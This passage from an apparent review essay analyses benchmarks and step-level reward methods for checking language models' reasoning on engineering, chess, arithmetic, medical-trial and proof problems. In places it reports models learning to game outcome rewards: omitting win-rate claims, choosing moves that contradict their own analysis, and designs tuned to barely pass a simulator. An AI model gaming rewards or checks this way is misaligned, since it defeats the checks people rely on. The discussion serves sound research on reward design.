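The R² calculation uses only five verifiers and leaves out a sixth, Math-Verify, that the team also trained with. Including it lowers R² to 0.59 for the 8B models and 0.85 for the 14B models. Math-Verify scores much lower on PRIME than the other five, yet the 8B model trained with it did slightly better than those trained with CompassVerifier and Qwen3-4B. A rule-based verifier could reasonably be treated separately, because its mistakes are mostly about format and a model can learn to write answers in a form it accepts. But people choosing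 a verifier would want to know whether a free rule-based one is good enough, and Math-Verify's PRIME score understates how useful it was for training here.

PRIME seems to measure something that outcome accuracy misses. For the same five verifiers, outcome accuracy gives an R² of only 0.55 for the 8B models and 0.44 for the 14B models. But the two best verifiers are also the strongest reasoners of the five, so general ability could explain both their PRIME scores and the results of training with them.

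It is unclear how far any of this applies to engineering. PRIME's full title and problem collection both include engineering, but the results table has columns only for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. None of the seven tests after training is specifically about engineering either.

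## Thermodynamics, hypersonic heating, diagrams and design: benchmarks beyond templates

Most of the problems so far give the solver nearly everything in words. Engineers also have to find material properties, decide which assumptions hold, read drawings and choose between designs with different strengths. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this. Newer models have overtaken most of the models tested, so the scores are more useful for comparing kinds of error than for judging the best current systems.

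### Property lookup in ThermoQA

Düzkar's *ThermoQA* (2026) contains 293 thermodynamics problems in three tiers. The first tier has 110 questions about the properties of a fluid in a given state, the second has 101 about single components such as pumps, and the third has 82 about whole cycles, such as a power station's. Models get no tables or software, so they have to recall or estimate every property. The reference values for air come from NASA formulas that match textbook tables, and the rest come from CoolProp, an open-source library of fluid properties.

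In one second-tier problem, the refrigerant R-134a enters a compressor at 200 kPa and −10 °C and leaves at 1.2 MPa. The compressor has an isentropic efficiency of 82%, which means that an ideal compressor, one that leaves the fluid's entropy unchanged, would need only 82% as much work. The question asks for every intermediate state. Standard refrigerant tables give approximately these values:

| Quantity | How to get it | Value |
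|---|---|---|
| Inlet enthalpy, h₁ | Look up at 200 kPa and −10 °C | 392.7 kJ/kg |
| Inlet entropy, s₁ | Look up at the same state | 1.734 kJ/(kg·K) |
| Ideal outlet enthalpy, h₂ₛ | Look up at 1.2 MPa and entropy s₁ | 430.1 kJ/kg |
| Work input, w | (h₂ₛ − h₁) / 0.82 | 45.6 kJ/kg |
| Actual outlet enthalpy, h₂ | h₁ + w | 438.3 kJ/kg |
| Outlet entropy, s₂ | Look up at 1.2 MPa and enthalpy h₂ | 1.759 kJ/(kg·K) |
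| Entropy generated | s₂ − s₁ | 0.025 kJ/(kg·K) |
| Exergy destroyed (lost capacity to do work) | 298.15 K × 0.025 | 7.5 kJ/kg |
| Second-law efficiency | 1 − 7.5 / 45.6 | 0.84 |

Four of the nine values are lookups, and the other five depend on them. Models often multiply by the efficiency, as they would for a turbine, when they should divide. Here that gives 37.4 × 0.82 = 30.7 kJ/kg, less than the 37.4 kJ/kg an ideal compressor needs. A program could reject the result without a reference solution, as long as someone had encoded the rule that a real compressor can't need less work than an ideal one.

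ThermoQA uses only reference checks. Text patterns and a small language model each extract the values from a response, and a program compares them with the reference. Each correct value has a weight, from 1 for an inlet property to 6 for the second-law efficiency in this problem. A value is correct if it is within 2% or within 0.5 units of the reference, whichever is more lenient. Efficiencies and other dimensionless results must be within 0.02.

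This tolerance is a poor fit for some steps. Two per cent of h₂ₛ is 8.6 kJ/kg, nearly a quarter of the ideal work. A model could get h₂ₛ wrong by that much and still earn the point, then lose the point for the work despite using the right formula, so the error would be marked one step too late. The 0.5-unit allowance is a more serious problem because, taken literally, it accepts any value from 0 to 0.525 for the entropy generated, so a model can hardly fail this step. Düzkar noticed the same problem with efficiencies and tightened their tolerance, but describes no such change for entropy.

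The zero point of enthalpy is also a convention. The question sets h at 200 kJ/kg for the saturated liquid at 0 °C. A model that uses another common convention, with zero at −40 °C, gets every enthalpy wrong by about 148 kJ/kg but still gets the right work, because the offset cancels when enthalpies are subtracted. The model has not followed the question, but its thermodynamics is correct.

The table gives the average scores, in per cent, over three runs in March 2026.

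| Model | Lookups | Components | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| Grok 4 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 80.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 |

Models scored well on property lookups overall, but much worse in some areas. They scored between 45.0% and 89.5% on the ten questions about water above its critical point, where liquid and vapour are no longer distinct and properties can change very quickly with temperature. At 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one model interpolated between remembered table values and got an enthalpy of 1,887 kJ/kg, 27% below the correct 2,586. On component problems, models scored 75% to 98% with water but only 44% to 63% with R-134a, which appears much less often in textbooks. However, only ten component problems use R-134a and most of them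 are about compressors, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar properties and how much from the reversed efficiency formula.

When Düzkar gave the models access to CoolProp in a preliminary experiment, lookup scores rose to nearly 100% but cycle scores barely changed, which suggests that most errors on cycles are in the reasoning. One such error is using a formula where it doesn't apply. Some problems specify that the heat capacity of air varies with temperature, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept using the formula for constant heat capacity, and scored 69.7% and 48.4% on the two kinds of gas-turbine cycle where this matters.

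A reference check catches this error at some temperatures and misses it at others. In another ThermoQA problem, air at 300 K is compressed to ten times its pressure, then burned with fuel to reach 1,400 K and expanded again. For ideal machines, the constant formula puts the compressor outlet at 579 K and air tables put it at 574 K, a difference of under 1%, so the wrong method passes. At the turbine outlet, the formula gives 725 K and the tables give 788 K, so the wrong method fails. The plain average in the runoff problem likewise passed or failed depending on the areas.

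The most common failure in ThermoQA is a missing value. Düzkar concludes that models get stuck on an intermediate state and skip what follows. This is plausible, but a program that only compares values can't distinguish a model that got stuck from one that did the step without reporting it.

### Choosing the formula for a heat shield

A vehicle that flies at more than about five times the speed of sound needs a heat shield, and engineers make the first estimates of the heating by hand. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) collects 420 such calculations from a graduate textbook, on subjects such as shock waves, friction near the surface and radiation. Choosing the formula is difficult because many hold only for a certain range of speeds or a certain kind of gas.

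The benchmark scores the answer and the derivation separately. An answer earns full marks if it is within 1% of the textbook's, 0.7 within 10% and 0.3 within 50%. For the derivation, an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the response with the reference solution and gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight criteria. The choice of formula counts for 20% of the total. Parameters, units and calculation count for 15% each, plausibility, interpretation and clarity for 10% each, and stating assumptions for 5%. On 62 problems that an expert also graded, the judge agreed fairly well with the expert, with a weighted kappa of 0.78 for the choice of formula.

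GPT-5.2 had the highest derivation score of the 12 ranked models, 87.9 out of 100, while the two weakest models scored about 13. GPT-5.2's answers were within 1% of the correct value on 51.9% of the problems and within 10% on another 29.0%.

Zheng and colleagues report that the most common error was choosing the wrong formula, which made up about 18% of the errors the judge tagged. Invented formulas or facts made up another 14%. These shares are rough because many of the judge's replies were cut off before they listed any errors.

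The team also gave two models either a calculator or a one-page formula sheet. The calculator raised GPT-5.2's derivation score by 2.1 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.7. The formula sheet raised them by 2.3 and 5.0 points. This supports the team's view for Claude, but the two aids helped GPT-5.2 about equally. The team seems to have used only 42 problems, because all six reported shares of answers within 1% are whole multiples of 1/42. If so, each aid fixed only one to three answers per model.

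In one problem, checking the final answer could not reveal the model's error because the question already stated the conclusion. The task was to prove that, at very high speeds, the pressure coefficient on a surface stops depending on the Mach number, the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the speed of sound. GPT-5.2 reached this conclusion using a simplified theory that holds only up to about Mach 3, and the judge gave the response 20 out of 100.

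A program could have found the flaw by substituting numbers. For a surface tilted by 10 degrees, the simplified theory's standard formula gives a pressure coefficient of 0.035 at Mach 10 and 0.017 at Mach 20. The coefficient halves, although the goal was to prove that it stays the same.

In five of the six models that Zheng and colleagues analysed in this way, between 11.9% and 14.3% of responses had an answer within 10% of the correct value but a derivation score below 70. They call this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but the cutoff doesn't reliably separate wrong reasoning from sound reasoning. A response with the right formula, parameters, units and calculation but no points on the other four criteria gets 65 and counts as wrong reasoning, while one with no points for its formula and full marks for everything else gets 80 and counts as sound.

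Stating assumptions was the weakest criterion for every model. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.92 out of 2 on it. When the prompt told the model to go through seven steps, including a check of whether each formula applies, its score rose to 1.61, so it could evidently state its assumptions when asked. Doing so did little to improve its choice of formula; the score for that rose only from 1.62 to 1.64. Examination problems usually give the assumptions, so they can't test whether a model would have noticed them.

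### Reading the diagram

Many engineering problems come with a drawing, and a model can misread it before it writes an equation. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 696 problems from five subjects, including dynamics and fluid mechanics. The models had to divide each solution into eight labelled stages. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each stage against the reference solution, starting from 10 points and deducting 2 to 10 for each error.

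| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 7.33 | 7.13 |
| Assumptions | 7.93 | 5.85 |
| Reading the diagram | 8.72 | 7.49 |
| Choosing equations | 8.14 | 4.40 |
| Planning the solution | 7.48 | 4.11 |
| Calculating | 4.34 | 2.30 |
| Interpreting the result | 7.51 | 4.96 |
| Final answer | 5.74 | 3.41 |

Both models scored highest on reading the diagram and lowest on calculating. Gemini's large drop came at the calculation. Qwen, a much smaller model, already lost more than half the points when choosing equations.

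These are the scores before the team's main adjustment, which multiplies each stage's score by the average score of the stages it depends on, divided by 10. For example, a flawless stage drops from 10 to 5 if the one stage it depends on scored 5. The adjustment lowers Gemini's diagram score from 8.72 to 5.81 because of faults in earlier stages. This may be a reasonable way to mark an exam, but the adjusted scores don't show where an error began.

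Even the unadjusted scores exaggerate the difference between stages. The prompt requires one or two sentences to identify the problem, while the calculation stage has to contain every substitution and intermediate result. Each error lowers a stage's score, and a longer stage has more room for errors. A number the model misread from the diagram may also first appear in the calculation.

The absolute scores mean very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 overall with all the adjustments. It scored 8.00 when the same judge graded all eight stages in a single call with no adjustments, and 0.95 when a different judge used the full method.

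Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between their judge and human graders, but the humans didn't grade the solutions independently. Nine students saw the judge's scores and rated each as about right, or as slightly or much too high or low. They rated 48.9% as about right. The team then created the "human" scores by moving the judge's scores by up to two points, so the two sets were almost bound to correlate.

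The average also doesn't show how much the effect of diagrams varies by subject. In a pilot study with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, misread diagrams caused more than half of the errors in some topics, including water pressure on surfaces, buoyancy and the twisting of shafts. In one thermodynamics problem, a drawing shows a piston with stops inside the cylinder. The model overlooked the stops and treated the whole compression as taking place at constant pressure, but the volume stays constant once the piston reaches the stops. A local check would miss this error because the arithmetic could still be correct. A text-only version would have to mention the stops, which would remove the difficulty.

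In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) found that models were much worse at reading diagrams. On 50 multiple-choice questions about thermodynamics, the best models of 2025 got 82% right overall, but accuracy on the questions with images often fell to chance. The two results are compatible because copying a length from a labelled sketch is much easier than working out what a curve on a graph implies.

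Another way to find where errors begin is to do part of the work for the model. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites text problems in three versions: one changes the wording and numbers, one adds the necessary formulas and constants, and one removes the engineering and leaves only the mathematics. On multi-step problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 points when the wording and numbers changed. It gained 16.6 points when it received the formulas and constants, and another 15.5 when only the mathematics was left. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.2 points and gained 2.4 and 2.5 from the same changes. So the small model's main difficulty was turning the situation into equations, which agrees with Qwen3-VL-8B's low score for choosing them. This method doesn't need a judge to assess each stage, but it assumes that the rewritten problems are equivalent.

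### Testing the finished design

A design problem usually has many correct answers, so no single reference derivation can cover them. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *EngDesign*, a benchmark in which a program simulates each design and tests whether it meets the requirements. The 101 tasks come from nine fields, including structures, robotics and analog circuits, and each has a reference design to show that it is possible. The model submits its reasoning along with the design, but the program simulates only the design. Each task is scored out of 100, with partial credit, and a design passes if it meets every requirement.

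Guo and colleagues give the example of a controller for the temperature of a stirred tank. A simplified version shows what such a test can certify. Suppose the controller heats the tank in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual temperature. The temperature then settles short of a requested change by the fraction

shortfall = 1 / (1 + k × G),

where k is the controller's gain, which the designer chooses, and G measures how strongly the tank responds to heating. The shortfall must be at most 5%.

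With G = 1, any gain k of at least 19 passes. For example, a gain of 20 gives a shortfall of 1/21, or 4.8%. A reference check that stored only k = 20 would reject most of these designs, while a simulation would accept them all.

The simulation can also reveal a problem that the derivation left out. Suppose the tank takes about ten minutes to respond and the thermometer reports each temperature one minute late. With a gain above about 16, the controller keeps reacting to old readings, and the temperature swings further and further from the target. A gain of 20 is then useless, but a step check would give the derivation full marks because every line is correct for a tank without the delay. The simulation would catch the problem only if its author had included the delay.

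A step check can find errors that the simulation misses. A designer who forgets G and uses 1 / (1 + k) still gets the right result for this tank, because G is 1, and the design works and passes the simulation. If the next tank has G = 0.5, the same method gives a gain of 20 again, but the actual shortfall is 1/11, or 9.1%. Checking the formula against a reference would have found the mistake the first time. Passing the simulation shows that one design works under the simulated conditions, but not that the method behind it is correct. This matters more to someone who wants to train or trust the model that designed the tank than to someone who only needs that one tank.

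In 2025, the best model on EngDesign was OpenAI's o3, which passed 34.4% of the time. No model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks. People who examined the failures of three models attributed most of the errors to missing engineering knowledge and violated constraints, and at most 9% to computation. With diagrams, by contrast, calculation was the weakest stage. Computation errors are probably rarer in design tasks partly because the simulator does much of the calculation.

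Simulation also gives a model feedback it can use. Guo and colleagues returned the scores, measurements and error logs to four models and asked for improved designs. After ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60%. The analog circuits still failed. Engineers work in a similar way, but repeated attempts at the same test can produce a design that only just passes it.

Simulation is useful for heat shields too. *AeroTherm-GPT* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model receives a shape, a material and the surface conditions, and must produce a working simulation. A separate program runs the simulation and checks it against the physics. TPS-CalcBench deliberately excludes problems that need simulation, so the two benchmarks cover different parts of the same job.

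### Trade-offs without a pass mark

Some design problems don't have fixed requirements. EngiBench illustrates its levels of difficulty with a delivery drone. At the second level, the task is to determine whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery is enough for a 6 km flight at 30 km/h, if the drone uses 180 watts on the flat half and 20% more on the uphill half. Each half takes six minutes, so the flight uses 18.0 + 21.6 = 39.6 of the battery's 88.8 watt-hours, and a program can check every step of this calculation.

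At the third level, the task is to design a drone system for city deliveries that balances range, payload and cost. A larger battery increases the range but leaves less capacity for parcels, and the question doesn't specify how much range is worth a kilogram of payload. Wind and ageing batteries add uncertainty, so a careful designer might keep 20% of the charge in reserve. A simulator could calculate the range of any proposed drone, but not which compromise is best.

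Zhou and colleagues took 43 problems of this kind from mathematical modelling competitions and graded the responses with criteria based on the official marking schemes. The criteria cover extracting information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing objectives and handling uncertainty. Language models scored the responses first, and people then reviewed the scores. The best models of early 2025 scored about 7 out of 10, and the human solutions averaged 8.74. The human solutions came from competition winners and top students, so they represent excellent work rather than an ordinary engineer's.

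Models were weakest at applying engineering knowledge and handling uncertainty. They did moderately well at weighing objectives, but their scores differed widely on individual problems. On one problem, Llama 4 scored 0 for weighing objectives because it never discussed the trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 compared the options systematically and scored 7.5. Llama 4 had done fairly well on the structured problems, which involved no trade-offs.

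This kind of marking rewards a good argument for a design, but nobody builds or simulates the result. A response could discuss range, payload and cost convincingly and still propose a drone that is too heavy to take off. A program could check the drone's weight against its available thrust, even if people have to judge the rest of the proposal.

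## Training models on checked steps

Gull and colleagues leave training on EngTrace's gold traces to future work, and little training of this kind has been done in engineering. *Engineering as Code* (2026), a proposal to bring software methods to engineering design, contrasts the field with programming, mathematics and chip design, where RLVR has worked with fast rewards from automatic checks. The evidence on step rewards therefore comes mostly from chess, school arithmetic, medical research and formal proofs. These experiments used small open models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the differences between rewards matter more than the absolute scores.

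### When outcome rewards give no signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every response gets the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

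On hard problems, every sampled response is often wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no correct answer. *VeriGate* reports that every response sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong on 45.6% of the training problems from MATH. After one round of outcome-only training, the figure was still 39.9%.

Step scores can separate responses that the answer check scores equally. In EngTrace, wrong answers from the four weakest models contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, so step scores would differ for many of them. *VeriGate* uses a learned process reward model to break ties, but only when every response in the group fails, so the less reliable step scores never override the answer check.

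Breaking a tie only helps if the check favours the better response. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers to the runoff problem. One uses the right formula for the coefficient but writes 0.663 instead of 0.633, and the other takes the plain average of 0.55. A local check gives two points to the first and three to the second, so training on it would make the plain average more likely. A check against the reference values gives each one point, so they stay tied. To favour the response with the right method, the trainer would have to compare formulas, as PRISM-Physics does.

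### Rewarding each claim in a chess analysis

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues tested a method they call verifiable process supervision. They worked mainly on chess because a chess engine can supply a reference value for most claims about a position.

The model is first trained to write in a fixed format. The team wrote out the chess engine Stockfish's analyses of 10,000 positions in this format and trained the model to imitate them. For each of three candidate moves, the analysis states whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate. It also gives the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning, and ends by naming the best move. Because each claim appears in a predictable phrase, a program can extract it by matching text patterns, without a language model.

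Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles follows, with the reward

R = R(format) + R(move) + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇).

R(move) is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each r scores one kind of claim from 0 to 1, the weights w add up to 1, and λ, which the team set to 1, balances the claims against the move. A missing claim scores 0. Some of the rules are:

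- **Chance of winning:** full credit within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's value, falling in a straight line to zero at 10 points. If the engine gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim earns about 0.51.
- **Continuation:** 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the next four moves, as long as they match the engine's line. Two correct moves followed by a wrong one earn 0.7.
- **Check:** credit only if the claim is right.
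- **Consistency:** credit if the final choice is the move with the highest stated chance of winning.

The consistency rule is a local check. The rules for the continuation and the chance of winning are reference checks that use the engine instead of a gold trace.

The weights change during training. The program keeps a running average μ of each score and calculates the room for improvement, h = 1 − μ. Each weight is proportional to e^(h/T), where T controls how strongly the weights favour weak areas. If two kinds of claim average 0.9 and 0.2 and T = 1, their weights are 0.33 and 0.67. A minimum weight ensures that training still covers what the model has already learned. In the experiment, the weight for recognizing checks fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps, while the weight for predicting continuations rose to 0.24.

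The table compares the two main models after imitation alone, after adding outcome rewards, and after adding both outcome and step rewards. Win-rate error is the average difference, in percentage points, from the engine's chance of winning. The other columns are percentages.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Win-rate error | Consistent choice | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
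| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome and steps | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 | 61.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 | 46.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome and steps | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 | 52.3 |

Outcome rewards more than doubled the share of best moves, but they also raised the win-rate error by 46% for Qwen and 112% for Llama, and cut consistency by 25% for Qwen and 68% for Llama (69% in the abstract). Adding step rewards preserved the gain in move choice but hardly improved it further. It also brought the win-rate error below its level after imitation, by 30% for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

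The win-rate error counts a missing claim as an error of 100 points. A model that wrote "50%" beside every move would never be wrong by more than 50 points, so Llama's average of 73 probably comes largely from claims it left out. For the versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, outcome-only training raised the error almost to its maximum and cut consistency almost to zero. Outcome rewards thus seem to have taught the models mainly to stop stating win rates, which earned no reward, rather than to state less accurate ones. Missing or degenerate analyses also count as inconsistent, so Kim and colleagues may overstate the inconsistency when they conclude that nearly 70% of Llama's choices contradict its own analysis.

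Some of the improvement from step rewards was also to be expected, because the team measured much the same things it rewarded. In a more independent test, three LLM judges rated analyses from models that chose the best move about equally often. On a scale of 1 to 5, the step-rewarded models averaged 3.42 and 3.27, compared with 2.58 and 2.27 for models trained on outcomes alone. But the outcome-only models in this test had never learned the fixed format, so the judges may have favored the step-rewarded models partly for their format.

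Changing the weights during training helped less than adding step rewards. It made a modest difference for models that had imitated 10,000 positions. For models that had imitated a million, it lowered the win-rate error to 18.7 points, compared with 22.0 for fixed weights. The step checks lengthened each training step only from 610 to 630 seconds because the team had run the engine beforehand.

### Better arithmetic without better answers

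Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K's school word problems with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. They used two local checks, rewarding the model when its calculations equaled their stated results and when its final answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Final answers correct | Calculations correct | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
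| Imitation | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Imitation, then outcome rewards | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then outcome and step rewards | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

Outcome rewards again made the answers less consistent with the reasoning but, contrary to the abstract, did not make the arithmetic worse. Step rewards improved both consistency and arithmetic by about 25 points, but raised the share of correct answers by only 0.3 points.

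*VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Its main reward depends on whether the final answer is algebraically equivalent to the reference. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each correct intermediate derivation raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Training an engineering model on local checks alone will probably produce tidier calculations but about the same number of correct answers. A likely reason is that many of the remaining wrong answers come from setting up the problem incorrectly, such as by taking the plain average of two runoff coefficients. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't discourage that kind of mistake.

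### Rules for assessing medical trials

Step rewards improved the answers more in a task where each step contributes to the decision. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a model to assess the risk of bias in medical trials, the risk that flaws in a trial distort its result. Reviewers of medical evidence follow guidelines that divide this judgement into fixed questions. To assess how a trial assigned patients to treatments, for example, they ask whether the report describes randomization, whether the method was really random, whether anyone could predict the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

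A program gives the model credit at each step for asking the right question and for answering it correctly. The model gets a separate reward for its final rating. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,400 assessments and tested it on 1,846 others.

| Reward | Ratings correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Final rating only | 81.5 |
| Final rating and the right questions | 83.1 |
| Final rating, the right questions and the right answers | 87.9 |
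| The right questions and answers, without the final rating | 40.2 |
| Final rating, with an LLM judge scoring the steps | 78.2 |

Checking the answers to the questions added 4.8 points beyond checking the questions alone. The full reward also beat the outcome reward on two other test sets, by 2.1 and 3.9 points. Using the LLM judge gave a worse result than using no step reward, although Pronesti and colleagues write that such judges improved on outcome-only training.

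The program applies exact rules, but the reference answers it uses may be wrong. The language model Llama 3.1 405B wrote the step labels, and it got only 68.4% of the ratings right when the team tested it on the task itself. The team ran a human check of the labels, but wherever a label is still wrong, the program rewards a wrong step.

Noisy labels might also explain the 40.2%. A model that answered every question correctly and followed the tree would have got the rating right without a separate reward for it. Either the model didn't learn the answers, or the labelled answers often lead to a different rating from the one the human reviewers gave.

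Pronesti and colleagues also prove that, with enough sampled responses per problem, training favours correct derivations on average. The proof assumes that correct derivations earn a higher average reward than incorrect ones. The result follows because GRPO compares each reward with a group average that lies between the two. Designers have to worry about the assumption because it can fail. In the runoff problem, a simple reference check gives one point to the valid solution that adds two separate flows, and two points to the lucky guess that reaches 1.90 from a plain average. Both would also earn the outcome reward, so training on a group containing only these two responses would push the model towards guessing.

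### Lean and the first error

A proof checker provides step labels without needing a reference solution. Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every part follows from its rules. Its users write proofs as sequences of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into step rewards:

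- If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
- In a failed proof, the first tactic with an error and all later ones get −0.1.

The program then subtracts the share of sampled proofs that passed, so that failures count for more on easy problems. If a quarter of the proofs passed, each tactic in a successful proof gets 0.75. In a failed proof, a tactic gets −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from the error onwards. Training adds this value to the usual outcome signal, but only at the first token of each tactic, which is normally the name of the command. Nearly all of the step signal still depends on whether the whole proof passed, because the first error changes it by only 0.05.

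The results on two problem sets, MiniF2F and ProofNet, are consistent with that small difference. The table gives the percentage of theorems a model proved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Starting model and test | Before | Outcome reward | Outcome and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
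| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Tactic rewards improved on outcome rewards by 0 to 1.3 points. When Kim and Yun scored each tactic on its own report and ignored earlier errors, STP-Lean's results fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Several of these differences are close in size to the variation between repeated runs.

The first-error rule makes sense for proofs, because no later tactic can fix a proof that contains an invalid one. It is less suitable for engineering calculations. In the runoff solution with the slip, the line 0.663 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.99 applies the right formula to a wrong coefficient. The rule would penalize this line as heavily as the slip, and the model could become less likely to use a formula it had used correctly. A local check would give the line full credit. For calculations, it may be better to penalize only the line where the error enters and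 let the outcome reward account for the wrong answer.

### Planting errors to train a checker

A program that can verify steps can also produce examples for training a process reward model, which can then judge solutions that no program can read. Chi and Wang do this with logic problems in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a chain of reasoning in which a symbolic prover has verified every step.
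2. Replace one step with an error that suits the rule used there.
3. Recalculate everything after the error as if the false result were true.
4. Test whether the false step follows from what came before it, and discard the example if it does.

The runoff problem shows how this would work for a calculation. The planted error is the plain average at the second step.

| Step | Correct chain | Chain with planted error | Label |
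|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | 5.0 + 10.0 = 15.0 | 5.0 + 10.0 = 15.0 | Valid |
| Coefficient | 9.5 / 15.0 = 0.633 | (0.30 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.55 | First error |
| Peak flow | 0.633 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.90 | 0.55 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.65 | Recalculated |

In the final test, the program applies the permitted rules to the areas and coefficients in the question. It gets 0.633 and cannot get 0.55, so it keeps the example. If the two areas were equal, 0.55 would follow from the question, and the program would discard the example to avoid labelling a true value as false.

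Recalculating the flow is also important, because a reward model could otherwise learn to look for a mismatch between the false coefficient and the original flow of 1.90. Here the last line agrees with the one before it, so the model has to find the step that introduced the error.

Some errors leave the value unchanged, and Chi and Wang test for these by checking the order of the reasoning. For example, a runoff solution could include the line C = 360 × 1.90 / (72 × 15.0) = 0.633 before the flow has been calculated. The coefficient is right, but it was worked out from the flow of 1.90, which is the answer the solution is meant to find. Checking which quantities each step depends on would catch this error, but checking the values alone would not.

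Planting errors makes the label for the first error far more certain than sampling continuations does. Chi and Wang used a language model's checker to pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Training the checker on planted errors raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best checkers trained on other kinds of data did almost as well, reaching 57.5% and 61.0%. The checkers trained on planted errors did clearly worse than these on one of the seven tests, which involves keeping track of objects.

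The benefit carried over only weakly to mathematics. F1 was 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and reached the 19.2 mentioned earlier with 20,000, so more data might raise it further. The method can plant only the kinds of error that its templates allow, and real solutions contain others.

Other work suggests that such training can transfer better. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes an earlier method, FOVER, which trained reward models on step labels from the logic solver Z3 and the proof checker Isabelle. According to *VeriBound*, the reward models also became better at checking mathematics and reasoning in ordinary language.

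Models that check engineering solutions could be trained on data from engineering too. EngTrace's templates already compute each step in code, so a program could insert an error into one step and recalculate the steps after it. Training on these examples might also help models catch misstated rules, which EngTrace's deterministic checks miss, if some examples paired a wrong formula with the right numbers.

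### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Training a checker may not require any of this step-level data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a method that trains checkers without step labels in the training data. The checker reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct overall. It gets a reward of 1 if the overall prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO then uses this reward to adjust the probability of the whole response, including the step labels.

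The method raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 training solutions. The new score is higher than those of all the trained process reward models in the comparison and of GPT-5.4 prompted as a judge (79.4), but slightly below o1-mini's 87.9.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with a bound from information theory:

I(thought; steps) ≥ H(outcome) − H(error) − H(outcome | steps).

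The left side is how much information the checker's written thought adds about which steps are valid, beyond its first reading of the solution. H(outcome) is the uncertainty after that first reading about whether the solution is correct. H(error) depends on how often the checker's final verdict is wrong, and H(outcome | steps) is the uncertainty that would remain if the checker knew which steps were valid. Suppose the first reading leaves a 50% chance that the solution is correct, so H(outcome) is one bit. If the checker's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, H(error) is 0.47 bits, and if the step labels nearly determine the outcome, H(outcome | steps) might be 0.1 bits. The thought must then add at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

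A checker could satisfy the bound without knowing where an error is, because just knowing whether a solution contains an error can provide up to one bit of information. The evidence that TIPS teaches a checker to locate errors comes from the experiments.

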